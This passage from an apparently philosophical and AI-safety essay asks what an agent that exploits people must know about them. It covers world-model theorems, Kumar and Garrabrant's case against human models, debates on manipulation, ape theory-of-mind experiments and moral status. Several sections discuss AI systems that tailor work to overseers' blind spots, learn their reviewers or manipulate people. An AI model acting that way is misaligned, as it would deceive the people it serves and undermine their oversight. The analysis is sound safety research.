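Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, tested a similar theorem in a small maze. An agent walks down a corridor to a fork and must go to the upper or the lower end, as instructed. In half of the trials, the controls for up and down are swapped without the agent being told. Agents without memory succeeded 19% of the time, which is worse than committing to one arm at random, while agents with memory succeeded 75 to 88% of the time. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to read the agents' internal states at the fork. It could not detect on the first visit whether the controls were swapped. After an agent with memory had tried one arm and come back, the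 classifier was right at least 97% of the time. Nobody had given those agents a label for the swap or rewarded them for reporting it.

### What follows about people

If human responses are among the states of the environment, the transition probabilities include facts such as how likely a tired customer is to buy cake when offered it. An agent that can reliably achieve a wide range of many-step goals involving people must then have a policy that encodes how they respond. A few habits that happen to work can be enough for an agent that exploits people in a narrow task, but not for one that has to do well at whatever goal it receives.

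The assumptions fit people poorly, though. In the proof, the seller returns to the same state 50 times, but hearing 49 offers changes a customer. If her memories count as part of the state, the seller can never return to it. She may also move away or stop answering the door, which would make some states permanently unreachable. The theorem fits a large population of similar customers better, where each offer goes to someone new. It gives less support to the claim that an agent must accurately model one particular person.

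The theorems don't establish whether an agent's world model has a separate variable for values or biases. They recover only the probability that the cake buyer buys cake when tired, and all three accounts of her give the same probability.

They also do not require an agent to know what a customer would have done otherwise. Suppose half of all shoppers buy a coat whether its price ends in 99 or is round. The ending may make no difference to anyone, or it may attract half of the shoppers and repel the other half, so that everyone's choice depends on it. Both possibilities give the same purchase probabilities for every price the seller could set. Nayebi proves that knowing such probabilities exactly does not in general settle questions of this kind. Yet finding out whether the ending misled a particular shopper requires asking what she would have done without it.

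An agent may not learn rare responses, as the 1% example showed. But Richens and colleagues measure competence by the probability of reaching a goal, and exploiters often care about how much they gain. A fraud that only one person in a hundred falls for can be very profitable if that person hands over her savings. A swindler therefore has a strong reason to learn about rare responses, even where the theorem does not imply that he must.

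Yamin and colleagues' result suggests when an agent would have to distinguish people who differ in their values or biases. They call two environments control-equivalent if the same actions are close to the best in both, for every relevant goal and in every state. Suppose two customers order cake in the evening, one because she likes it when she is tired and the other because her judgement fails when she is tired. A seller who only calls in the evening can treat them as control-equivalent. If he can also take orders at noon, the best action may differ between them, and a highly competent seller would then need a variable in memory that separates them. That variable would track whether a customer orders cake at noon. Whether it also tracks a bias depends on why she orders what she does.

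### What an agent with one goal needs to know

Decision theorists have a measure of how much a distinction matters to an agent, the value of information. It is the expected utility of choosing after learning some fact x, minus the expected utility of choosing without it:

VOI = E[ maxₐ EU(a | x) ] − maxₐ EU(a)

The first term averages over what the agent might learn. If no possible answer would change its choice, the value is zero.

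Suppose the seller thinks the two kinds of customer are equally common. As before, taking an order at noon earns him 1 from the customer whose judgement fails in the evening and 2 from the one who likes cake when tired, an average of 1.5. If he calls in the evening instead, he can sell cake to either, but the trip costs 0.5 and leaves him 1.5. If he knew which kind of customer he had, he would call on the first in the evening and take the second's order at noon, earning an average of 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.75. The information is therefore worth 0.25 per tired evening.

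If he could only call in the evening, it would be worth nothing, because he would do the same in both cases. Even when it has value, a note of what each customer orders at noon would give him all of that value.

The value equivalence principle, which Christopher Grimm and others proposed in 2020, applies a similar idea to whole models. It starts from the fact that an agent which plans ahead uses its model to calculate expected values. For a policy π, the value of a situation s is the expected reward now plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

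Σₐ π(a | s) × [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, γ the weight of the next period relative to this one, and v(s′) the value of the next situation. Two models are value equivalent, for a set of policies and a set of functions v, if this calculation gives the same result under both models for every policy and function in those sets, even if the models differ in every other way.

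Suppose that after a hard sell a customer is delighted with probability 0.3 and regrets her purchase with probability 0.7. If delighted and regretful customers each bring in 5 in future sales, the expected future value is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 5 = 5. A model that merges delight and regret into "has bought" gives the same answer, as does one that swaps the two probabilities. A seller who cares only about sales loses nothing by using either model.

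That changes if customers who regret their purchase return the goods or warn their friends. The two situations then have different values, and a planner that merges them will make mistakes. It also changes if the agent's goals change. Grimm and his colleagues showed that as the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models remain equivalent to the true environment, until only a perfect model is left. This fits the theorem about general agents, which shows that competence at many goals requires knowledge that competence at any single goal might not.

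Asking only whether an exploiter has a world model is therefore misleading. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) observes that researchers use the term for anything from predictors of physical dynamics to video generators, and that a model only has to capture the properties relevant to its purpose. An exploiter with one goal may accurately model when people buy but have no information about whether they are glad they did.

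### Building agents that do not model people

If an agent learns only the distinctions its tasks require, developers might be able to build capable systems that know little about people. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant urged AI safety researchers to put more effort into developing such systems. They defined a human model as anything a system learns in order to predict human preferences, approval or other behaviour. They did not regard their arguments as decisive, but thought developers should model people either very well or not at all.

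Kumar and Garrabrant's main reason is that people will have to check what such systems produce. Suppose a system designs a transit network for a new city, and experts find the plan convincing. If the system knows nothing about people, the experts' approval is good evidence that the plan works, since the system could hardly have tailored it to their blind spots. If the system has a model of what they approve of, the plan may be good, or it may only look good to them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, where a high mark is weaker evidence of knowledge if the student studied past papers instead of learning the material.

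They also worry about programming errors. A system that pursues the wrong goal will probably do more harm if the goal refers to human preferences. With a sign error, for example, a system meant to satisfy those preferences might work to frustrate them, while a puzzle-solver would only fail at puzzles. A good psychological model would also help a faulty system guess which mistakes its overseers are likely to make. Finally, a detailed model of a person might matter morally for the same reasons a person does.

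Kumar and Garrabrant accept that removing the human model does not remove all pressure towards deception. If engineers reject designs that look flawed, adjust the system and try again, they select for designs that pass their inspection. Suppose 10% of a system's designs are good, 5% are bad but convincing, and 85% are visibly bad. If the engineers keep going until a design looks good, the one they accept will be bad one time in three, even though the system knows nothing about them. The selection happens outside the system, much as the wasps' choices shaped the orchid. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the pressure inside a system that searches for whatever people will approve. This seems right when engineers inspect a few designs and the system searches through millions, but the difference would shrink if they automated the inspection and inspected as many designs.

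A practical difficulty is that useful tasks reveal information about people. To design a good transit network, for example, a system must be able to predict when passengers travel and how far they will walk to a stop. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even abstract puzzles carry some information about their designers. The amount varies widely, though. By Nayebi's argument, a system that only proves theorems does not need to distinguish a tired customer from a rested one, because none of its goals depends on the difference. Someone would still have to turn its theorems into something people want, and Kumar and Garrabrant admit that it is unclear how to do this without a human model somewhere in the process.

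Garrabrant and Rohin Shah debated human modelling in an exchange published in August 2021. One objection to leaving out human modelling is that a system under human oversight learns about its overseers. Once a reviewer's verdict determines whether the system succeeds, the reviewer is part of its environment. If two reviewers want different things, a system that does well with both has to tell them apart, for the same reason that the agents in the maze had to remember which way the controls worked. The system may learn about its reviewers slowly, because a yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information. A thousand verdicts therefore carry at most a thousand bits, far less than a library of human writing. Written comments would reveal much more. Developers could limit the feedback, but this would give them less control over what the system learns to do.

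Another objection is that a sufficiently general learner would build the missing skill once it had a use for it. A system that can work out unfamiliar physics from a few experiments might learn to predict people from a few conversations. This is plausible, but the proposal would still have some value. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent without an adequate model has to learn as it goes, and the speed of its interactions limits how fast it can learn. People respond slowly, and a system that starts without a model of them would have to make its early mistakes in front of the people it might later exploit, who may notice a clumsy first attempt at manipulation.

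The proposal also depends on what developers train their systems on. Kumar and Garrabrant thought an AI trained in virtual environments would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. As Zhu notes, large language models learn from internet-scale text, which is full of descriptions of what people do and what happens as a result. These models have therefore already learned about people before anyone gives them a task.

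## Whether an accurate model of people must contain beliefs and desires

An agent that must predict people in many situations needs a world model, but the theorems about competence don't establish what that model contains. It could be a behavioural model, which links circumstances directly to actions, or a mentalistic model, which attributes beliefs and desires to people and predicts that they will do what these make reasonable. Philosophers have debated whether an accurate predictor could do without a mentalistic model, and psychologists have asked much the same question about apes.

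### Martians who predict people from physics

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls predicting behavior from beliefs and desires the intentional stance. The predictor treats a person as a rational agent, works out what that person ought to believe and want given their situation, and expects them to act accordingly. The method cannot predict exactly which stocks a trader will buy, but it can justify confidence that a particular trader will not buy utilities today.

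The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that sufficiently intelligent Martians could predict every human movement from physics alone, as an engineer can predict a thermostat. They would never need to mention beliefs, so beliefs would seem to exist only from the point of view of a less intelligent observer.

Dennett replies that these Martians would miss an objective pattern in the world they are observing. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they predict the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But they would not see that he could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and that the market would have reacted in the same way.

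Dennett also imagines a contest between a Martian and a human, who overhear Mrs Gardner's phone call with someone who is bringing the boss home within the hour and will buy wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but he has to calculate every turn of the car and a near-collision at a junction, so the human's success without them looks like magic to him.

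In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. For example, listing the colour of every dot in a picture of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the picture was printed as alternating black and white bars with some errors, it is usually shorter to describe the bars and then list the errors. When a random 1% of the dots have the wrong colour, an efficient code needs about 73 bits for the errors. At 25% it needs about 730, and at 50% it needs all 900, so no pattern remains.

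Attributing beliefs and desires reduces the computation needed to predict behavior, as well as the length of the description. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. An observer could predict its next move by calculating the states of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, but it would take far less computation to assume that it will make the best move and work out which move that is. Similarly, an observer can easily predict that a man will duck when someone throws a brick at him by assuming that he sees the brick and wants to avoid it. Trying to predict this by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals through his nerves would be hopeless.

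### What the Martians would lose

Suppose a Martian wants the stockbroker to order 1,000 shares instead of 500. He can use physics to predict how the broker would respond to each thing he could do, then choose the action with the highest expected utility. He can do this even if he lacks a good explanation of the broker's behaviour. He doesn't need to know in general that different finger movements can place the same order, because he can calculate the effects of each movement separately.

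The Martian does have to recognise when he has succeeded. An order can take countless physical forms, and if he wants one, he must count them all as the same outcome. His goal therefore requires him to recognise part of the pattern. But he could group orders this way without attributing beliefs to anyone or asking why people place them.

No real agent can calculate like this. Ten words chosen from a vocabulary of 1,000 make 10³⁰ possible messages, most of them nonsense. Trying them all on a simulated broker, at a billion simulations a second, would take more than 30 trillion years. Someone who knows that the broker fears missing a rise in the price can ignore nearly all of these messages and write about a coming rise. Attributing beliefs and desires to people helps an exploiter find promising actions as well as predict their effects.

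Dennett's argument is therefore strong for agents with limited data and computing power. They need some compact pattern in human behaviour, and beliefs and desires provide one that works, but it does not follow that they need this particular pattern. The philosopher Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to find a better one. Dennett doubts it but does not rule it out, and he adds that a more accurate description can take too much effort to use. In one of his examples, Jones bets on a simple pattern with many exceptions and Brown on a complicated one with few, and both can get rich. An exploiter who loses little when he fails, like the swindler with his messages, can rely on a simple pattern as Jones does.

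An agent can also use a pattern without having a concept of it. Dennett himself says that the rules of good thinking need not be written down in a thinker, any more than the principles of aerodynamics are written in a bird's wing. Similarly, a predictor might contain a variable that changes whenever a person learns something, and use that variable to predict her behavior, without being able to consider whether she believes what she learned.

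Dennett argues that the Martians must at least have the concepts of belief and desire. They observe, theorise and communicate, so they have to see themselves as having beliefs, even if they never see humans that way. This is convincing for a Martian who makes a bet with a human, because he has to treat his opponent as someone who expects something and wants to win. It is less so for a pricing program, which predicts what customers will do but never has to discuss its predictions with anyone.

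The pattern may not even determine what a person believes. Dennett imagines two interpreters, Brown and Jones, whose accounts of a woman named Ella generally agree, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones does not. Each account is sometimes right where the other is wrong, and each interpreter treats his own failures as noise. Dennett thinks there could be no deeper fact about which account gives her real beliefs, even if one of them is right about the suicide. Unlike the rival accounts of the cake buyer, these two make different predictions, so an exploiter could choose whichever makes more money.

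John McCarthy's *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) suggests a reason for such indeterminacy. McCarthy, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, held that concepts like belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that demanding a definition for every possible state of the world needlessly destroys them. On this view, a predictor that no longer needed the approximate theory might stop using the concept of belief without having shown that the concept was wrong.

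### Inferring values that nobody has observed

Modelling people's beliefs and desires may be most useful for predicting their choices when there is no record of relevant behaviour. Few people have ever shown by their behaviour that they don't want a scorpion in their bedroom. Yet de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is highly confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want one. His reason is that a scorpion threatens health and bodily integrity, which the cousin almost certainly values.

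De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values have a rational structure. People value many things because they expect them to lead to other things they value, so a predictor can infer unknown values from known ones. He writes the value of an outcome o to a person as

V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is how much she values o for its own sake. Each further term concerns another outcome xᵢ, such as having the flu. The term is the expected value of what happens with xᵢ if o occurs, minus the expected value if o does not, using her own probabilities.

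Suppose Miriam gives having the flu a value of −100 and not having it a value of 0. She thinks her chance of catching it is 10% if she is vaccinated and 30% if she isn't. The expected values are −10 and −30, so vaccination is worth 20 to her, provided she doesn't care about being vaccinated for its own sake. A predictor who knows this can also work out how much she would value something new, such as a nasal spray. If she believes the spray would reduce her risk from 30% to 20%, it would be worth 10 to her.

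Because the formula uses her beliefs, it also shows how someone could exploit her. A seller who convinces her that her risk of flu without a vaccination is 60% raises the vaccination's value to her from 20 to 50, although her attitude to the flu has not changed. A behavioural model could predict the effect of this lie if its data included people's responses to similar lies, while the mentalistic model can predict it from what she wants and what she would believe after hearing the lie.

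De Font-Reaulx accepts that statistics are sometimes enough to predict people's preferences. A music service can use other listeners' tastes to predict whether someone will like an unfamiliar band. He thinks this approach fails for unprecedented events and for highly personal situations, where there are no similar cases to learn from. But whether an event counts as unprecedented depends on how the predictor describes it. A catastrophe may be new in its details and still resemble dangers people have written about for centuries, so a model trained on a lot of text might predict attitudes to it without a separate step that reasons from one value to another.

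The structure also helps only to the extent that people follow it. Knowing that the cake buyer values her health is not enough to predict that she will buy cake on evenings when she is tired. The model also needs some account of her error. And the inferences start from values that someone has already identified, so if those were inferred from her behaviour, the problem of separating values from biases returns. An exploiter therefore has a reason to use a mentalistic model, particularly in new situations, but the values in it may not really be hers.

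### Agency and manipulation

Even if accurate prediction favours some mentalistic notions, it may undermine others. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues this about agency and manipulation in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026). He says that people ordinarily think of the will as a cause that has no cause itself. If Bob lies to a woman about what a button does and she presses it, people trace the action to Bob's will instead of hers, and so they say that he manipulated her.

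But human decisions do have causes, including biology, circumstances and what other people say. Byrnes argues that the better someone can model a person, "the less coherent is the idea that they are expressing their agency". He compares this to balancing a pile of rocks. Someone who does this well knows how the rocks will respond to each push and has no use for the idea of letting them express themselves. He expects increasingly capable AI systems to see people in a similar way.

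This does not contradict Dennett, who is discussing a different concept. A predictor could give up the idea of an uncaused will and still attribute beliefs and desires, which can have causes. Knowing exactly how an advertisement made someone want a car is no reason to deny that he wants it. It is hard to tell, though, whether the advertisement informed him or manipulated him. True information can also change what people want, so a change in someone's desires does not prove manipulation.

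If Byrnes is right, an exploiter could become very good at changing what people want without classifying that as manipulation. He thinks this already happens among people, since those who become skilled at influencing others mostly describe their work as counsel, inspiration or leadership.

Commenters on Byrnes's post tried to redefine these notions without assuming an uncaused will. One appealed to control theory, in which a system controls for a quantity if it keeps pushing the difference between the quantity's actual and target values towards zero. A thermostat controls for temperature in this sense, even though its behaviour has causes. Byrnes agreed that such precise notions exist and overlap with ordinary ones, but he thought it pointless to argue about whether "wanting" refers to the precise notion or only resembles it.

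Another commenter defined deception as communicating falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give another agent false beliefs, which lead that agent to act in a way that serves the deceiver's preferences. This definition covers the case of Bob and the button. It uses the concepts of belief and preference, though not free will, so anyone who applies it must describe the victim in terms of mental states. It leaves out cases in which someone changes another person's desires without giving her a false belief.

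A third reply started from a principle due to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, which concerns how people should regard their own future opinions. In its simplest form it is

P₀(A | P₁(A) = x) = x

P₀ is a person's probability now, and P₁ is her probability later. If she learned that a mechanic's report would make her 80% confident tomorrow that her brakes are faulty, she should be 80% confident today. The principle fails for changes that she doesn't trust. If she learned that four glasses of wine would make her 80% confident that she is an excellent driver, she should not become more confident now. The commenter calls a change of opinion legitimate if it satisfies the principle, and proposes that AI systems avoid causing illegitimate changes.

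This explains why someone can object in advance to a change that she would welcome afterwards, such as acquiring a taste for heroin. But the commenter expects the full account of which changes are legitimate to be as complex as human values. Byrnes found the word helpful, but for the same reason he doubted that it could give him a simple definition. An exploiter would therefore have to know which influences someone trusts to tell whether it was manipulating her, though it would not need to know this merely to influence her.

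John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency, gave an indirect argument that some natural notion of non-manipulation exists. He reasoned that a general problem-solver probably divides its problem into parts and works on each separately. If the process working on one part could further its own task by taking over the others, the system would keep being diverted from its original problem. A capable system must therefore have some way to stop its parts from manipulating one another. Byrnes replied that human minds don't consist of such separate parts, and that people avoid the problem by keeping the larger goal at the back of their minds. Wentworth acknowledged that his argument doesn't show what the notion is. The argument also concerns how parts of a single agent treat one another, so an agent that had the notion might never apply it to people.

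Other commenters thought that people could draw the line by judgement, because some cases are clear even if there is no sharp boundary. For example, someone who asks a coach to change her habits has consented to the influence. A commenter pointed out in reply that such consent isn't reliable, because some people later conclude that their coach or therapist manipulated them. The replies make it plausible that a predictor could have usable notions of deception and manipulation, but none shows that it would need them to predict people accurately.

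### Reading behaviour and reading minds

Psychologists have long asked whether apes have a theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. Chimpanzees do manipulate one another. For example, a subordinate male may use his hand to hide a sign of sexual arousal from a dominant male. Povinelli and Vonk (2003) point out in *Chimpanzee minds* that the deceiver wants a certain behaviour, such as the dominant male staying where he is. He has to know how his own actions affect that behaviour, but he need not think about what the dominant male sees.

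Povinelli and Vonk think that chimpanzees form general categories of behaviour rather than merely learning separate responses to separate signals. A chimpanzee that sees another purse his lips and bristle his hair can recognise a threat display and expect a charge, but whether it also attributes anger to him is an open question.

An experiment by Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello shows why this question is hard to settle. A subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee waited on opposite sides of a room while an experimenter hid food in one of two cups. The subordinate was more likely to go for the food if the dominant had not seen where it was hidden. The subordinate may have been reasoning about what its rival knew, but it could also have relied on a rule such as "don't go after food that a dominant was facing when it was hidden".

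The researchers ran a control in which one dominant watched and a different one then entered the room. Subordinates again seemed to take account of who had seen the food. But they could have followed the same rule, applied to each rival separately. Povinelli and Vonk argue that no further control of this kind can help. Anyone who infers that a rival knows something must infer it from his behaviour, such as the direction he faced, and could use that behaviour to predict what he will do without considering what he knows. Philosophers call this the logical problem.

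Economy of description doesn't settle whether the predictor must represent mental states either. Suppose there are ten signs that a rival has seen some food and ten things he might do as a result. A predictor with a rule for each pair needs 100 rules. If it uses the signs to set a single variable and predicts his actions from that variable, it needs only 20. This is the kind of saving that makes a pattern real in Dennett's sense. But the variable could stand for "knows where the food is" or for "was present and facing the food". Povinelli and Vonk accept that apes have such variables, but deny that the known behaviour of chimpanzees requires them to stand for mental states.

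Humans may rely less than they suppose on attributing mental states when they predict what others will do. Andrews (2005) considers the possibility that such attributions play no significant role in most human predictions. If so, studying chimpanzees' predictions would be the wrong way to find out whether they can attribute mental states. For example, a driver who expects the car ahead to stop at a red light hardly needs to consider what its driver believes.

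### An experiment with a barrier

Povinelli and Vonk proposed a test that avoids this problem, adapted from a suggestion by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes. A chimpanzee tries on two buckets and finds that she can see through the blue one but not the red one. She then begs for food from two people, one wearing each bucket. If she prefers the person in the blue bucket, she must have used her own experience, because she has never seen anyone else wear the buckets and so can't have learned how people behave in them.

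*Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (Kano, Krupenye et al., 2019) reports a version of this test with 29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans. A white cloth barrier replaced the bucket. The cloth was see-through from close up for 24 of the apes and opaque for the other 23, but both kinds looked the same from a distance. An experimenter showed each ape objects beside the barrier and then behind it.

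All the apes then watched the same video while a device tracked their eyes. In it, a man watches someone in an ape costume hide an object in one of two boxes. The man goes behind the barrier. The costumed character moves the object to the other box, then takes it out and leaves with it. When the man returns, he reaches towards the space between the boxes for six seconds. An ape should expect him to search the first box if it thinks he could not see through the barrier, but it has no reason to expect him to search either box if it thinks he saw everything.

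Kano and colleagues scored each ape by subtracting the time it spent looking at the second box from the time it spent looking at the first, then dividing by the sum of the two. An ape that looked only at the first box scored 1, and one that looked at both equally scored 0. Seventeen apes looked at neither box and had no score. Among the other 30, those who knew the barrier as opaque favoured the first box more than those who knew it as see-through (P = 0.033). The 13 apes in the opaque group looked at the first box significantly more than at the second, but the 17 in the see-through group did not. The 11 apes in the opaque group that had not faced the same sequence of events in an earlier study had an average score of 0.52, which corresponds to spending 76% of their looking time on the first box.

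The result is suggestive but not strong. The researchers also recorded which box each ape looked at first, and the groups did not differ on this measure (P = 0.46). Testing two measures at the usual 5% threshold can raise the risk of at least one false positive to nearly 10%. Kano and colleagues reply that looking time has given more consistent results than first looks in other studies too. But attempts to replicate the human version with this order of events have mostly failed.

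Evidence from related tests is mixed. In earlier experiments, chimpanzees did not use their experience of a see-through visor or mask when begging from people or following people's gaze. They did use such experience when they could steal a competitor's food, perhaps because they cared more about the outcome. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports that dogs failed a comparable test.

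Even a stronger result could be explained without assuming that the apes attribute mental states to others. The apes may have learned only that the barrier blocks a line of sight, and then applied a rule that people search for an object where they last had a clear line of sight to it, which doesn't involve the experience of seeing. Kano and colleagues accept that further tests are needed to exclude this explanation, though they think the apes at least applied something they had learned about themselves to someone else.

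An ape that wants to steal food does equally well by tracking a rival's line of sight or the rival's knowledge, as long as the two go together. They don't if, for example, the rival hears from someone else where the food is, or has poor eyesight. An agent that exploits people faces such cases all the time, since people learn much of what they know by talking.

### Tracking beliefs without representing them

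Until recently, the debate was over whether apes represent beliefs or only behaviour. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, describe a third possibility, that someone can track what others believe, within limits, by representing simpler states that usually accompany beliefs.

A person encounters an object when it comes within her field of view, and she then registers it at the place where she most recently encountered it. A predictor that stores these registrations can infer that she will look for the object there, even if someone has since moved it. For example, if a woman puts her purse in a drawer and leaves, and a thief moves it to a cupboard, the predictor still predicts that she will go to the drawer. It doesn't need the concept of a belief that could be true or false, because a registration only relates a person, an object and a place.

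Because the system is this simple, it should fail in predictable ways. Suppose a con man rents a flat to a woman under one name and, in disguise, sells her insurance under another. She sees the insurance salesman in a café and doesn't realise that he is her landlord. A predictor limited to registrations tracks only one object, the man himself, and she has registered him at the café. If she wants to complain to her landlord, it predicts that she will go to the café. She won't, because she doesn't believe that her landlord is there. Predicting this requires some representation of how she thinks of him.

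Butterfill and Apperly's proposal is also a theory about humans. Low, Apperly and colleagues argue in *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults* that people have both kinds of system. Infants, children and adults share an efficient system that tracks belief-like states, and a more flexible system that represents beliefs as such develops later. If this is right, adults make some predictions about others without using the concept of belief, even though they have that concept.

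This difference determines which schemes an exploiter can plan. An exploiter that tracks only registrations can hide things from people and take things while nobody is looking. It could not work out in advance that a false name would deceive someone, though it might find out by trial that false names work. To plan frauds that depend on mistaken identity, on what one person thinks another has promised, or on a rumour about a rumour, it would need to represent something closer to full beliefs, or have a behavioural model with very extensive data about such cases.

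### Models trained on what people do and write

Centaur shows how well a model trained on behaviour can predict people's choices. Researchers built it by further training a language model on written records of 160 psychological experiments, which included more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people. They reported in *Nature* in 2025 that it predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than specialised psychological models did in almost all the experiments they compared.

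Psychologists dispute whether this makes Centaur a model of cognition. It was trained to predict people's choices, which it could do correctly without using the processes that people use. "Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind" found that when Centaur made whole series of choices by itself, they differed systematically from those of people. This is a reason to doubt its use as a simulated victim, but it doesn't settle whether Centaur contains anything like beliefs and desires, since a model can attribute these to people and still predict them badly. Centaur is also a poor test of what a model can learn from behaviour alone, because the language model it is based on had already been trained on a great deal of text about what people think and want.

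To find out whether such a model tracks beliefs, researchers have to look at its internal states. They can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read from those states whether, say, a character in a story knows that someone has moved her keys. If the probe succeeds on new stories, the information is present, but the model might not use it. The probe could also be detecting something other than belief, because a text about a character who left the room differs in many ways from one about a character who stayed.

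A stronger test is to change the model's internal state without changing the text. Suppose researchers alter the part that the probe reads so that it indicates that the character saw the keys being moved. If the model then predicts that she will look in the new place, and its other answers stay the same, that part of its state affects its predictions. If nothing changes, the probe has found information that the model doesn't use to predict where she will look.

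Two earlier examples show why both tests matter. In the maze with swapped controls, the classifier's success did not show that the agents used the signal it had found. In the chatbot that encouraged only susceptible users, some internal variable had to be driving the answers, but comparing users did not show where that variable was or whether it represented gullibility, dependence on the chatbot, or just a certain style of description.

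Even after finding the variable and changing it, one would still have to work out what it means. Dennett's thermostat example offers a way to approach this. A simple thermostat has a state that one might call the belief that the room is too cold. But the same device could control the water level in a tank if it were attached to different equipment, so nothing about it makes its state concern temperature in particular. If it could also see people shivering, conclude from a map that it is in a cold place and order fuel, it could do far fewer other jobs without being rebuilt.

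By this standard, a variable that only switches a chatbot between two styles of advice is little evidence of how the chatbot models its users. A variable would be hard to interpret as anything but a representation of a person's beliefs if it changed when she saw something, heard about it or could have worked it out, and if it altered predictions about what she would say, buy and look for. Such a variable would be useful to an agent that exploited people through many different schemes, whether or not the agent had a word for belief.

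## Whether a complete model of the world must represent moral status

An exploiter that tracks what people believe must also track their moral beliefs, because these affect what people buy, vote for and put up with. But a model could contain everyone's opinions about which beings matter for their own sake without representing which beings actually matter.

### Forecasting a protest

Representing moral status could mean three things. A predictor might represent the natural features on which many philosophers think moral status rests, such as sentience (the capacity to feel) and having interests. It might instead represent people's beliefs about moral status, or the moral fact of whether a being matters for its own sake.

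Suppose a laboratory in a city of 100,000 adults wants to forecast how many will sign a petition against an experiment. Based on past cases, it expects 2% of those who think the experiment wrongs the animals to sign. The table gives invented figures for three experiments.

| Experiment | Pain it causes | Adults who think it wrongs the animals | Expected signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery on dogs | Severe | 80% | 1,600 |
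| The same surgery on pigs | Severe | 30% | 600 |
| A harmless diet trial on dogs that people wrongly think is painful | None | 80% | 1,600 |

A forecast based only on the animals' pain would predict as many signatures for the pigs as for the dogs, and none for the diet trial. To predict the signatures, a forecaster mostly needs to know what the public believes. Pain still matters for longer-range forecasts, because an employee might film the surgery on the pigs, or an inspector might show that the diet trial is harmless, and what they find depends on what the animals actually feel.

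Once the model includes both the pain and the beliefs, adding moral status would not improve this forecast, so the value of information about it is zero. Two forecasters who agreed about the pain and the beliefs would both expect 600 signatures even if they disagreed about whether pigs matter for their own sake, and no signature count could show which of them was right about pigs.

A predictor can represent a belief without sharing it. An atheist who studies religion can predict who will fast during Lent, but she has to understand the doctrine well enough to know how believers will act on it. Similarly, a predictor may need to understand well what people mean when they say that an experiment wrongs an animal. An exploiter with a detailed model of people may therefore have the concept of moral status, but only as part of its description of their opinions.

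### The burning cat and the vapour trail

Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, raises the same doubt about moral facts in general. He compares two observations. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." A passer-by sees children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight, and immediately thinks that this is wrong. Neither reasons consciously, and both use concepts they learned earlier. In that sense, the passer-by observes wrongness as directly as the physicist observes a proton.

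Harman argues that the two cases differ in what explains the thoughts. The physicist's training partly explains his thought, but it is reasonable to add that a proton caused the trail. If his training alone explained the thought equally well, the observation would not be evidence of a proton. To explain the passer-by's thought, we need to mention the children, the burning cat and her moral sensibility. Adding that the act really is wrong does not seem to explain anything more. Even if the children burn the cat "because it is wrong", what moves them is their belief that it is wrong.

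Nobody can see wrongness or numbers, but physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe. Harman thinks that nobody ever seems to need a purely moral assumption to explain an observation. If he is right, an agent that keeps only what improves its predictions will keep arithmetic and can omit moral facts.

The comparison with arithmetic suggests a possible exception. The easiest way to predict the total an accountant will write under a column of figures is to add up the column, since accountants usually get sums right. If thoughtful people usually got moral questions right in the end, working out the moral truth might be an efficient way to predict their opinions. But a predictor could instead work out what follows from the moral premises a person already accepts, which would predict her conclusions whether or not those premises were true.

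If an agent's model of the world omits moral facts, it doesn't follow that there are none. Harman points out that scientists might be able to explain colour vision entirely in terms of surfaces, light and eyes. He would conclude that facts about colour reduce to these other facts, not that nothing has a colour. Similarly, facts about the average American citizen don't explain observations of any particular American, but they can be defined in terms of facts that do. Moral facts might reduce to facts about interests, roles and functions, just as what makes a watch good may be that it keeps time accurately.

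Harman finds the case for moral facts weaker than the case for colours or for the average citizen. It is simpler to say that something looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue than to describe the physics, so people will go on mentioning colours. The term "average citizen" can be defined precisely. Harman sees neither advantage in moral facts, but he leaves open both nihilism, the view that there are no moral facts, and ethical naturalism, the view that they are natural facts.

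### Explanations that mention wrongness

The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts do explain things. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, a course handout on his paper, he counts an assumption as irrelevant to explaining an event only if, had the assumption been false, the event would still have happened and we could have explained it equally well.

The test is whether the passer-by would still have thought the children were acting wrongly if they had not been. Sturgeon assumes that moral facts cannot change without some change in the non-moral facts. For the children not to be acting wrongly, they would have to be doing something else, such as stroking the cat, and then she would probably not have condemned them. The wrongness of the act therefore passes the test. The badness of slavery also passes, because if slavery had been less bad, it would have caused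 less suffering, and the movement against it in the United States would probably have grown more slowly. But the judgement of someone who hates children and condemns whatever they enjoy would fail, because that person would have condemned them for stroking the cat too.

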